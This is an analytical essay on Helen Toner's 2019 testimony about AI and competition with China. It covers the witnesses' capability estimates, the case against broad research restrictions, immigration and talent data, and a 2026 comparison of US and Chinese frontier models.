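# Helen Toner's 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on artificial intelligence

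## What was the hearing, and how strong did its witnesses think China's AI was?

On 7 June 2019 Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, testified in Washington about artificial intelligence (AI) and competition with China before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), which advises Congress. She argued that broad limits on AI research would hurt the United States more than China, and that America's main advantage was its ability to attract foreign researchers. She also thought that people exaggerated both the value of Chinese data and AI's role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. How much these points mattered depended on how good China's AI was, but she wrote little about that in her prepared statement. Another witness, Jeffrey Ding, gave the fullest assessment, and Toner gave her own view in response to questions.

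Congress created the Commission in October 2000. Its mandate, according to the hearing's web page, USCC's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), is to monitor, investigate and report each year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. Its twelve members can recommend laws but not pass them. The June hearing was the fifth in preparation for the 2019 report. The first ninety minutes were on AI, followed by new materials, batteries and nuclear power.

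The two co-chairs opened with somewhat different worries. Lee (2019), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Thea Lee*, was mostly concerned with industry. She said China had a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese firms were ready to commercialize discoveries from American laboratories that taxpayers had helped fund. She partly blamed Washington for its lack of supportive policy and American companies for outsourcing production. Cleveland (2019), in *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland*, spoke about military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of linking civilian companies and research institutions with the armed forces. She feared that American universities and corporations could become "unwitting partners" in it, because China's military could freely use the results of research that looked civilian.

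Lee had in mind the plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China would match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Within a year, 15 of the 31 provincial-level governments had written their own AI plans, and their combined industry targets for 2020 were nearly three times the national one. Ding described all this in his written statement and expected parts of it to disappoint. A Chinese semiconductor fund launched in 2014 had spent only a fraction of its $150 billion allocation and had produced no advance at the technological frontier.

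### Toner and her statement

Toner was then Director of Strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that Georgetown had founded that January and that had not yet published any studies. According to the USCC biography for the hearing, she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, then lived in Beijing for nine months to study Chinese AI as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre. This was her first testimony before the Commission. She later sat on OpenAI's board, until November 2023. In September 2025 she became CSET's interim Executive Director (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025), and she is now its Executive Director.

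Toner began with definitions, which the commissioners seem to have needed, judging by the full record, USCC's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). She told them that AI is an umbrella term for ways of getting computers to do things that seem smart. In older systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, people wrote the rules by hand. Since about 2012 the most successful approach has been machine learning, in which the computer uses statistics to learn from many examples how an input (such as an image) relates to an output (such as a label for what is in it). In her written statement she called AI a general purpose technology, economists' term for something like electricity that can affect every sector. She contrasted it with dual-use technologies such as rocketry and nuclear energy, for which military use is one of the main uses rather than a small part of the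 whole.

Toner expected broad restrictions to slow American laboratories and drive people away, because AI researchers publish openly and work across borders. She considered skilled people a key area of competition and data a much weaker source of advantage than many assumed. She wanted Congress to condemn the abuses in Xinjiang without using them as a reason to restrict AI research. She asked for easier immigration for AI workers, money for standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and more funding for basic research.

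### Ding's counts

Ding was a doctoral candidate at Oxford who wrote a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. He told the Commission that China was not poised to overtake the United States. He thought much of the talk to the contrary suffered from an "AI abstraction problem", in which people used "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, so it was unclear what a claim about who was ahead meant. He therefore assessed national capability in parts, looking at research inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and separate subfields such as computer vision.

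| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patent applications that applicants also took to other countries | 32% | 4% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 83% above | 15% below |
| Firms among the top 20 research spenders in software and computer services, 2018 | 12 | 3 |
| Share of world funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 38% | 48% |
| Facial-recognition patents, 2017 | under 150 | 900 |
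| Military patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract, 2003–2015 | over 700 | under 100 |

China led the world in the raw number of AI patents and papers, but Ding argued that the lead shrank or vanished once he adjusted for quality. He also found that China had many AI practitioners but few top experts, and that the open-source software underneath most AI projects came mainly from American developers. China was ahead in facial recognition, where surveillance created demand and the police shared data with companies.

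I think the conclusion was reasonable for 2019, but the individual rows deserve different amounts of trust.

Filing abroad costs money, so it roughly indicates how much applicants value an invention, but it also depends on where they plan to sell. A Chinese firm with a huge home market has less reason to file in Europe or Japan. Ding cited an econometric study which found that subsidies inflated Chinese patent counts by more than 20 percent. The 900 facial-recognition patents need the same discount, though it would not eliminate a sixfold lead. The row on research spending is weaker. Ding had criticized a House subcommittee for using China's total research budget as a proxy for AI spending, yet his own row ranks software companies by their total research budgets. The military patent data end in 2015, two years before the State Council's plan, and armed forces keep much of their best work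 secret. Ding conceded that patents were an imperfect guide to military work, but replied that contractors often patent the components of secret systems.

These figures describe the resources and past output of the two countries' research systems. They help in judging which country is likely to stay ahead, but they don't measure what a Chinese AI system could do compared with an American one, or give the size of any lead in months or years.

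Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked Ding to argue against his own view, and Ding gave two ways he might be wrong. A shift to new kinds of chips could give latecomers an opening, or the United States might keep inventing while China put the inventions to use faster. Ding still expected the American lead to last, partly because he thought accidents would damage public trust less in the United States than in China.

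### Kania on the military, and Toner's answers

Elsa Kania, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied the People's Liberation Army (PLA) through Chinese-language sources. She was also a research fellow at CSET. By her account, PLA strategists expected warfare based on networked information to give way to "intelligentized" operations, which would use AI in weapons, command and planning. Xi Jinping had called for faster progress towards this in October 2017. The navy was working on autonomous submarines and the air force on drone swarms, and a new defence technology institute had gathered several hundred researchers. The PLA also had fewer old weapons to maintain, which might let it adopt new ones sooner than the American military could.

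Two commissioners, Michael McDevitt and Kenneth Lewis, pressed Kania for proof that China meant to surpass the American military, not just equal it. She pointed to remarks by Xi and by the general in charge of the Chinese military's science and technology commission, and to a 2017 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. These sources are good evidence of ambition but much weaker evidence of results. Kania acknowledged that many projects were at an early stage, that the PLA had no settled doctrine on AI, and that it was short of talent.

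Former senator James Talent, one of the commissioners, asked whether Kania and Ding disagreed. Both said they did not. Toner tried to reconcile their accounts by saying that Ding had studied current capabilities and Kania had studied intentions. She said China was clearly paying attention to AI but, judging by the available indicators, had "not yet had significant success". Kania objected at once, citing hypersonic weapons and the PLA's use of machine learning on satellite images. So the witnesses did disagree about how much the military effort had already produced, and patent counts could not settle the question. Toner shared an employer with Kania and had written with Ding in *Foreign Affairs* the year before.

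Lee then asked whether there would be an inflection point in AI and whether the United States would recognize it before it was too late. Toner doubted there would be a clear one. She suggested thinking of AI as the next wave of continuing improvement in software, which had changed society and warfare enormously without any single sudden turn. She named the Pentagon's way of buying software and storing data as its most important AI-related problem. Ding partly disagreed. He saw a clear jump in image recognition, where neural networks had raised accuracy from around 80 percent to above 90, but he added that the steam engine's economic effects took some 80 years to appear. Kania chose talent as her indicator and thought China could have a major advantage in it in 10 or 20 years.

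### The gap in 2026

Researchers can now test Chinese and American models on the same tasks, which nobody on the panel did in 2019. The most careful public comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the model solves the task with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. Fitting this formula to many models and tasks gives every model a score on one scale, where 200 extra points mean three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1260, which gave GPT-5.5 roughly twelve times the odds. DeepSeek's score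 was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, and at this pace models improve a lot in eight months.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private ones deserve more weight. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, reached an estimate similar to CAISI's. It found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

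Press reports more often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to use because a percentage of a test score cannot show how far behind Chinese models were. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent and counted 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The Stanford figure came out in April, when Bloomberg's average was several times higher, so the two must use different scales. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3 percent. The Bloomberg figures are some evidence that Chinese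 models were catching up in the first half of 2026.

The strongest case for parity came in July 2026 with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat the leading American models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its release as a reset of the race. A week later the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published hacking results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in browser software, it never achieved full control of the target, which the best American models did about 20 times. These tests were preliminary and covered one field, but they make it hard to argue that the American lead had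 gone. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and that Chinese laboratories were under pressure from export controls, which require government permission to send certain goods or knowledge abroad.

Ding's forecast has therefore held for seven years, at least for the most capable models, though the margin is only months, which few readers of his table would have guessed. Toner's remark about a lack of significant success was a fair reading of the indicators in 2019 but is now out of date. Her answer to Lee has held up better. In Epoch's data, no Chinese model has led at any point since 2023, although the gap has widened and narrowed. The comparison with ordinary software looks weaker, given that the odds improved twelvefold in about eight months. These tests cover commercial models,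 so they don't bear on Kania's claims about the PLA, and the 10 to 20 years she gave for talent have not passed.

Toner's emphasis has changed too. In 2023 she wrote another *Foreign Affairs* essay, with Jenny Xiao and Ding, which played down China's progress in language models. It predates every Chinese model discussed here. By October 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner* page, she was explaining how China's open-source strategy differed from American reliance on big technology companies. In April 2026 she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSET (2026) reported that she cited "distillation attacks" by Chinese firms on leading American AI companies. If those firms owe part of their progress to distillation, the seven or eight months partly measure how long it takes to copy an American model,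 and a Chinese laboratory without access to one would be further behind.

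## Why did she argue against broad limits on AI research?

Toner advised Congress against trying to keep American research from China across the whole field of AI, although this was one obvious policy if the United States was ahead in 2019. She accepted narrow restrictions, provided the government explained its reasons and worked with people who understood the technology.

### The argument

Toner began with her distinction between general purpose technologies, such as AI, and dual-use ones, such as rocketry. She argued that limits on rocketry mostly affect missiles, but military uses were only a small part of AI, so limits on AI research would mostly affect civilian work in areas such as healthcare, energy, transport and translation.

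Toner then explained that AI researchers posted most of their results in a free online repository, and that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft let their staff publish much of what they found. In her written statement, she listed the benefits of this openness. Laboratories could test and build on each other's results, and researchers in different countries could easily work together. People who changed jobs settled in faster, and beginners could teach themselves from online material. American laboratories would work more slowly if they could no longer share freely.

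Toner also argued that broad limits would drive researchers away. She explained this most fully a few weeks after the hearing, on a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. Under American rules, a laboratory that lets a foreign national work on a controlled technology is treated as having exported it, even if the work takes place in the United States. This is called a deemed export. Many people in American AI laboratories were foreign, so broad controls would have turned much of the laboratories' daily work into exports. Toner expected the best researchers to leave. She thought Americans would look to Canada or Britain, and that some of the Chinese and Russians might go home. China would still have everything that other countries published.

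The claim about openness was correct and easy to check in 2019. The claim that military uses are a small part of AI is a judgement that depends on how one measures them, since a use can account for little of a technology's economic value and still decide wars. Toner said on the podcast that electricity had changed military communications, transport and supply chains, and she expected AI to spread through armed forces in a similar way. If so, civilian research helps the military in many small ways, which is what worried the Commission.

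The line between dual-use and general purpose technologies is also blurry. Toner gave biotechnology as a typical dual-use technology, although most of it is medicine and farming, and Ding said at the same hearing that people had hyped it as a general purpose technology. Kania reported that Zhou Ji, the head of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, expected AI to be the most important dual-use technology of the coming decades. Whether controls are wise therefore depends less on the label than on whether a government can contain the technology at all.

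Toner suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a sentence to see if it still makes sense, a test she credited to Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. A plan to keep advanced statistics inside the United States sounds hopeless. Wiblin gave a counterexample from the Second World War, when the Allies used the serial numbers on destroyed German tanks to estimate how many Germany had built, and had good reason to keep the method secret. Toner replied that this was a specific application, comparable to one machine learning model or one dataset for training a critical system. She thought it would be much harder to stop statistics in general from spreading.

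Her prediction that researchers would leave had the least evidence behind it. It was an informed guess, based on working closely with AI researchers in San Francisco and talking to others in China, but she cited no case in which broad limits on AI research had driven people out. The nearest she came was a single comparison with offensive hacking, where states do keep their techniques secret. She suggested, plausibly, that hackers accept this because their work is purely for attack or defence, and that they might be less willing to "sit in a windowless basement" if it could also transform healthcare or education.

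### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Toner's main evidence about collaboration with China came from Microsoft Research Asia, which she called one of China's best AI laboratories. In December 2018 it announced 40 research grants, 23 of them to Chinese institutions. She listed the Chinese grants alphabetically by author and described the first five. These covered AI for rehabilitation, conversational question answering, picking out objects in video, machine translation and system architecture. She concluded that a typical collaboration made a small advance on a basic problem and shared it with the world.

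Taking the first five grants in alphabetical order was a fair way to avoid cherry-picking, but five is a small sample. If six of the 23 grants had been worrying, the chance of finding none of them among the first five would be $\binom{17}{5}/\binom{23}{5}$, or about 18 percent. A grant's topic is also a poor guide to how the research will eventually be used. For example, work on detecting objects in video is basic research, but it is also useful for surveillance.

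Two months before the hearing, AFP (2019) reported in *Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows* that researchers at the same laboratory had written at least three papers in a year, on topics including face analysis and machine reading, with scholars linked to the National University of Defence Technology, which China's Central Military Commission oversees. Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told AFP that the methods could well be contributing to the crackdown in Xinjiang. Senator Marco Rubio said the work made Microsoft complicit in human rights abuses, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing*. Kania cited the Financial Times's report on the papers in her own testimony, and thought there was reason to reconsider even long-standing partnerships with prominent institutions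 such as Tsinghua University.

Microsoft replied that this was fundamental research, that it complied with American and local law, and that the company published it so everyone could benefit. Andy Chun, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, made much the same point as Toner, telling AFP that the authors were showing the whole world how to reproduce their work.

The three papers show that a list of five harmless-sounding grants missed the collaborations that people were most worried about. Three papers are too few to show that military partnerships were typical, and Legarda spoke only of what the methods could be doing. Publication is only a partial defence, because co-authors also pass on skills that don't appear in the paper. Richard Silberglitt, a RAND scientist on the hearing's next panel, raised this problem with new materials and wanted case-by-case reviews of joint research.

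Toner preferred to inform researchers rather than restrict them. She suggested, for example, that the government tell them about links between Chinese institutes and the state. This would help when Chinese military scientists hid their affiliations, as Kania said some had done. It would have made little difference to Microsoft, because the word "defence" in its partner's name already indicated a military link.

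### The commissioners' objections

James Talent agreed that openness was a great American strength, but he feared that Beijing would let the United States pay for the research and then take the results. Toner shared this concern. However, she thought AI differed from something like rocket fuel, where a researcher can take an outstanding formula home and use it immediately. In her view, much of America's strength lay in companies that China couldn't simply steal, and in TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook that was by far the most widely used for building AI. She thought worldwide use of these platforms strengthened the two companies and the United States in a way that foreign researchers could not use to their own benefit.

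Ding cited a 2018 Chinese government white paper, which found that the main developers of 66 percent of the world's open-source AI software were based in the United States, against 13 percent in China. He said that such software helped companies recruit top people, shape technical standards and attract users. The white paper's contributors, who included Baidu and Huawei, wanted China to compete in this area and so had a reason to stress its weakness, but the gap is so large that some exaggeration would not erase the American lead.

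Toner was right that a Chinese researcher couldn't take over Google's position as the maker of TensorFlow, but that researcher could use TensorFlow for free, including to train a military system. Platforms like TensorFlow gave America influence without denying China much. Kania added that China was launching its own platforms for medical AI, self-driving vehicles and smart cities.

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are now Chinese. By Toner's reasoning about platforms, if the United States gained when the world built on its software, then China presumably gains when the world builds on its models. Much of this work still relies on American software such as PyTorch, so the United States has lost its lead in open models but kept it in the software underlying them.

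Kenneth Lewis asked what the United States gained from having so many Chinese students and workers in AI, and whether they would take their knowledge home and use it against America. Toner answered that they gave their talent to American companies and universities, and that while in America they were not working in China. She saw some risk in specific areas such as weapons, but otherwise doubted that a student could take home anything concrete that was not already on the internet.

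This is hard to reconcile with her case for immigration. If everything important is on the internet, it's unclear why having the researchers is so valuable. They must have skills that papers don't convey, and those who go home take these skills with them. America still benefits on balance if most of them stay, as Toner said they did, but then the argument depends on how many stay rather than how much is online.

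Her answer to Lewis is also weaker now because leading laboratories publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. An engineer who leaves a company like that may know a lot that isn't on the internet. Her prediction that restrictions would drive away the best researchers also looks somewhat weaker, since companies that stopped publishing have still hired them. These companies pay extremely well, though, and requiring a government licence for each foreign employee would be a much heavier restriction than secrecy.

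Roy Kamphausen pointed out that America's technology companies are global and not national champions in the Chinese sense. Toner replied that the American commercial and political environment had produced them, and she suspected the question was partly about Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google chose not to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after employees protested, and some people in Washington concluded that Silicon Valley would work with China but not with its own government.

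Toner considered this overstated and gave the example of an enormous Pentagon cloud-computing contract that Amazon and Microsoft both bid for. Later events support her view, since in 2022 the Pentagon awarded the contract's replacement to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Kamphausen's broader point is still valid, because Microsoft Research Asia belonged to an American company and was, by Toner's account, among the best laboratories in China.

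Jeffrey Fiedler's position was closer to Toner's than it may have sounded. He said that governments had generally failed to regulate science, and he wanted Washington to decide which applications to block. But he had little patience with requests for careful targeting. With Xinjiang in mind, he said everyone could see that a cattle prod should be sanctioned, but once the harm became less direct he heard "all kinds of intellectual arguments". His complaint applies equally to Toner's advice that restrictions be "highly targeted". Unless it is clear beforehand which restrictions would qualify, anyone can use that advice to oppose any particular one.

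### Which controls would pass her test?

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that a restriction makes sense only if the technology can be contained and researchers are willing to accept that containing it is desirable. Missile technology meets both conditions. Published methods, chips and trained models differ considerably in how well they meet them.

ResNet, a way of training much deeper image-recognition networks, is an example of research that fails both conditions. Microsoft Research Asia published it in 2015, and anyone could copy it, as researchers all over the world did. One of its four inventors later joined Facebook, and another became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company. ResNet also helps computers read medical scans, so researchers would have fought any attempt to restrict it. An American rule could hardly have kept it out of China, since Microsoft's researchers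 invented it in Beijing.

Advanced AI chips are much easier to contain than ideas. They are physical objects that very few companies can make, and officials can block most legal sales even if smugglers get some through. Chip controls also depend less on researchers' consent, because a ban on selling chips to China leaves American laboratories free to publish and hire. But chips are as general as AI itself, since the same chip can train a model for hospitals or for missiles. Toner's point about general purpose technologies therefore still applies to controls on equipment, but less strongly than to controls on ideas.

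The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Toner's statement had no section on computing power, so these controls are not evidence for or against it. Elsewhere in the USCC record, Ding gave a hint of their importance by quoting Tan Tieniu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan told Chinese legislators in 2018 that American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE had been a disaster, and he wanted China to learn its lesson about importing high-end chips and basic software.

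The effect of the chip controls is hard to estimate. Chinese laboratories are behind, but Ding already judged China to be behind in 2019, three years before the controls began. Nobody can observe how the laboratories would have done with all the chips they wanted, so the controls could explain much of the lag or only a little of it.

The parameters of a leading 2026 model are harder to classify. They are files on a company's servers, and its staff already treat them as secret. In 2019 Toner compared a single model to something a country might protect, so both of her conditions seem to hold as long as the company can prevent theft. When Commissioner Michael Wessel raised the theft of data and algorithms, she said that no amount of U.S. investment in defensive cybersecurity would be too much.

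In 2019 a model usually did one job, so a control on one model would have been narrow. But a leading model today can write software, do research and answer medical questions, so a control on it affects much of what Toner meant by the whole field. A rival may not even need the model's files, since it can train its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation.

The U.S. government has nevertheless tried to control AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).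 The models became available again on 1 July.

This was narrower than what Toner had warned about, because it applied to two products and not to research. It was still blunt, since withdrawing a general-purpose model stops its medical and commercial uses along with any dangerous ones. It lasted less than three weeks, too short to test whether researchers would leave.

Toner still doubts that containment can work. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that once one developer reaches a dangerous capability, it becomes cheaper and easier for others to reach it, so governments should use the time before others catch up to prepare. When she testified about distillation in April 2026, she was more worried about Chinese companies copying American models than she had been in 2019. The two positions are compatible, because slowing copying can be worthwhile even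 if preventing it is impossible. But she had told Talent that China could not simply steal the strength of America's AI companies, and distillation lets it take some of that strength.

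## What did she ask Congress to do about talent, research money and standards?

Toner wanted the United States to strengthen its own research rather than restrict access to it. When Commissioner Thea Lee asked what would put the country on the right path, Toner said that basic research and immigration were by far the most obvious investments, but that both were politically difficult. She called immigration policy a "self-inflicted wound" because outstanding researchers who would love to work in America could not.

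Her three specific requests were for easier immigration, money for NIST's standards work and more basic research. She had the most evidence for the immigration request. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, a short summary of the testimony, mentions only immigration reform and standard setting.

### The talent figures

In her written statement, Toner reported that 59 percent of computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States were foreign-born. More than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering at American universities intended to stay after graduating.

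Both figures use computer scientists as a proxy for AI researchers, because official statistics did not count AI researchers separately, and the two groups may differ. An intention to stay is also different from a stay rate, the share of foreign graduates still in the country a set number of years after their degree, because graduates can fail to get a visa or change their minds. When Toner spoke to the Commission, she did not limit her claim to doctoral students. She said that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese computer science students would stay if they could and largely did. That claim is broader than her written figure supports, since new graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree usually have a harder time getting a job and a visa than those with a doctorate.

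Doctoral graduates' intentions were a good guide to whether they stayed. In 2022 three CSET researchers, Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot, studied foreigners who had earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2000 and 2015. About 90 percent of the Chinese graduates and 87 percent of the Indians still lived in the United States in early 2017. Two CSET studies from late 2019, which Toner had promised the Commission, found that more than 80 percent of foreign graduates of AI-related doctoral programmes stayed for their first years of work, and attributed some of the departures to visa rules.

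Ding gave the Commission several estimates of the number of people working in AI in the United States and China. He separated practitioners, who can apply existing AI software to a problem, from experts, who can lead research. The research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, counted 78,700 AI workers in the United States and 39,200 in China, using a definition close to Ding's definition of practitioners. Element AI, a Canadian company, placed 41 percent of the world's experts in the United States and 2 percent in China. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimated China's whole talent pool at about 65 percent of America's, but ranked China sixth for top talent.

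The 2 percent figure is almost certainly too low, because Element AI relied heavily on LinkedIn profiles and few Chinese researchers had one. But the Tsinghua ranking also suggests that China trailed, and Tsinghua had no obvious reason to understate China's position. All these counts go by where people work, so a Chinese scientist at Stanford adds to the American total. If Toner was right about immigration, part of the American lead in Ding's figures came from immigration and could shrink if fewer people came.

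### Numbers and screening

Commissioner Kenneth Lewis asked how many Chinese students and researchers worked on AI in the United States. Toner didn't have a number, but she recalled a figure of around 20 percent for workers in Silicon Valley and offered to follow up. Lewis replied that "twenty percent doesn't tell me anything", according to USCC's transcript. He had a point, because nobody can weigh the harms and benefits of a visa policy without knowing how many people it affects. Kania could add only that, by some estimates, the Chinese military had sent several thousand of its scientists abroad, some of them in AI. Lewis also worried about what they would take home, and Toner thought most of it was already online.

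Commissioner Andreas Borgeas asked about restricting university admission or funding for people with known or suspected state sponsorship. Toner agreed that some applicants with strong ties to "institutions of concern" should not get visas, but she thought they were a very small minority and that long delays for everyone else were harming the country. She wanted better ways to target the risk. Kania suggested paying more attention to the organizations that recruit scientists for the Chinese government, including innovation centres in Silicon Valley and Boston.

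Better targeting is hard when few applicants are a risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 applicant in 100 is a real risk, and that a check stops 90% of risky applicants and 10% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 applicants, it would stop 90 risky people and 990 harmless ones, or eleven harmless applicants for each risky one. The ratio stays poor unless the check very rarely stops harmless applicants.

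The Commission shared the worries of Lewis and Borgeas. All twelve members approved its *2019 Report to Congress*, dated 14 November 2019, which contains 38 recommendations. In one, the Commission asked for a study of the risks from Chinese students and researchers at American universities, and the results could have given Lewis the number he lacked. The recommendations on technology did not include easier immigration for AI researchers.

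In May 2020, without waiting for good numbers, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported military-civil fusion. President Biden kept the ban. CSET researchers estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or roughly a fifth of the Chinese students who would otherwise have started graduate degrees in science and engineering. This group is much larger than the "very small minority" Toner had in mind because the ban is based on where people studied, which is easy to check but is weak evidence about any one applicant.

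### Visas since 2019

Toner told Borgeas that Congress could create a clearer path from student to permanent resident, cut processing times and paperwork, and reconsider the limits on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. She said these limits hit China especially hard, which seems to be a slip. The H-1B cap doesn't distinguish between nationalities, and universities are exempt from it. Employment-based green cards, which give permanent residence, do have a limit by country, normally 7 percent of the yearly total, so Indian and Chinese applicants wait much longer than others.

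Congress came close to granting much of her request in 2022. The House passed a bill that exempted people with doctorates in science and engineering from the green card limits, but the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, did not include the exemption. The H-1B limits also remain at 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

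In September 2025, Trump raised the fee for a new H-1B visa to $100,000. He said this would protect American workers from losing their jobs to lower-paid foreigners (Daily Herald, *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas*, 2026). In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026) sided with 20 states and struck down the fee, ruling that the administration had exceeded its authority. In July, a court rejected the administration's attempt to revive it.

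While it lasted, the fee probably did less damage to the group Toner discussed than the headlines suggested. The administration exempted most foreign students already in the country who were switching to a work visa, so a Chinese graduate of an American university could usually avoid it. The fee fell mainly on people recruited from abroad. A leading AI company could easily pay the $100,000, but for a university, the fee could exceed a postdoctoral researcher's annual salary.

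On balance, immigration policy has moved away from what she asked for. The legal routes are much the same as in 2019, but screening of Chinese applicants is stricter, and applicants have less reason to trust that the rules won't change before they finish a degree.

### Do Chinese researchers still come, and do they stay?

Top Chinese AI researchers who were already in America have mostly stayed. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, had identified leading AI researchers from the papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later traced 100 top Chinese researchers from this group who had been working at American institutions, and 87 of them still were in 2025. They had strong careers and, in many cases, permanent residence, so they were the least likely to be pushed out by visa trouble. Still, a loss of 13 in 100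 is small for six years that included a pandemic, the 2020 ban and a series of failed prosecutions of Chinese-born academics.

MacroPolo's figures for newer researchers look different. MacroPolo repeated its count for the 2022 conference and recorded where the top fifth of AI researchers had earned their first degrees and where they worked.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
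| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

If nearly everyone working in China also earned their first degree there, the share of top Chinese-educated researchers who worked in China rose from a little under 40 percent to about 60 percent in three years. Papers at one conference are an imperfect measure, and Chinese institutions were submitting many more of them by 2022. But the rise is too large for those factors alone to explain, and it happened well before the H-1B fee.

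DeepSeek is a good example of this. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them only briefly. Ding had told the Commission that more than fifty Chinese universities had adopted a new degree subject in intelligent science and technology, which was meant to produce researchers like these. Kania had warned that China might eventually have the advantage in talent.

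Toner's stay rates were right and have held up well, but a stay rate only covers people who came to the United States. The Commission could not have learned from her figures that a strong Chinese laboratory would soon be able to hire most of its staff at home. This weakens one of her arguments to Lewis, that Chinese researchers in America "are also not working in China". Each one is still a gain for America and a loss for China, but the loss matters less now that China has many more researchers. The American case for immigration is arguably stronger than it was, since the United States produces only 18 percent of top researchers but employs 42 percent.

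### Money for basic research

Basic research looks for general methods without a particular product in mind. Toner called it the backbone of the American advantage in AI. She said the U.S. government had made no major effort to strengthen basic research since deep learning took off, while China and many other countries had.

According to Ding, the U.S. government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and one Chinese ministry planned to spend $950 million a year on AI projects. Google's parent company alone had a research budget of nearly $15 billion, though only part of it went to AI. Another few hundred million dollars from Congress could still matter, because companies mostly pay for work they expect to profit from. Ding pointed out that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had backed driverless cars and conversational assistants long before they were commercial products.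 Federal grants also pay for doctoral students, whom companies later hire, so this request supported the one on talent.

Ding was more cautious about spending than Toner. He cited Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer, who argued that past American efforts to train more scientists had ended in a bust, with many graduates unable to find research careers and younger people put off the field. Michael McDevitt asked whether the country's response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, held any lessons. Ding thought the response had produced useful institutions, including DARPA's forerunner, but that Americans had overestimated Soviet technology at the time and that innovation now came more from companies. Experienced AI researchers have not faced a bust, and companies pay them extraordinary sums, but it's less clear that beginners are safe from one.

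The Commission preferred to work through companies and recommended extending the research tax credit. The credit rewards firms for research they choose themselves, so it does little for the university research Toner discussed.

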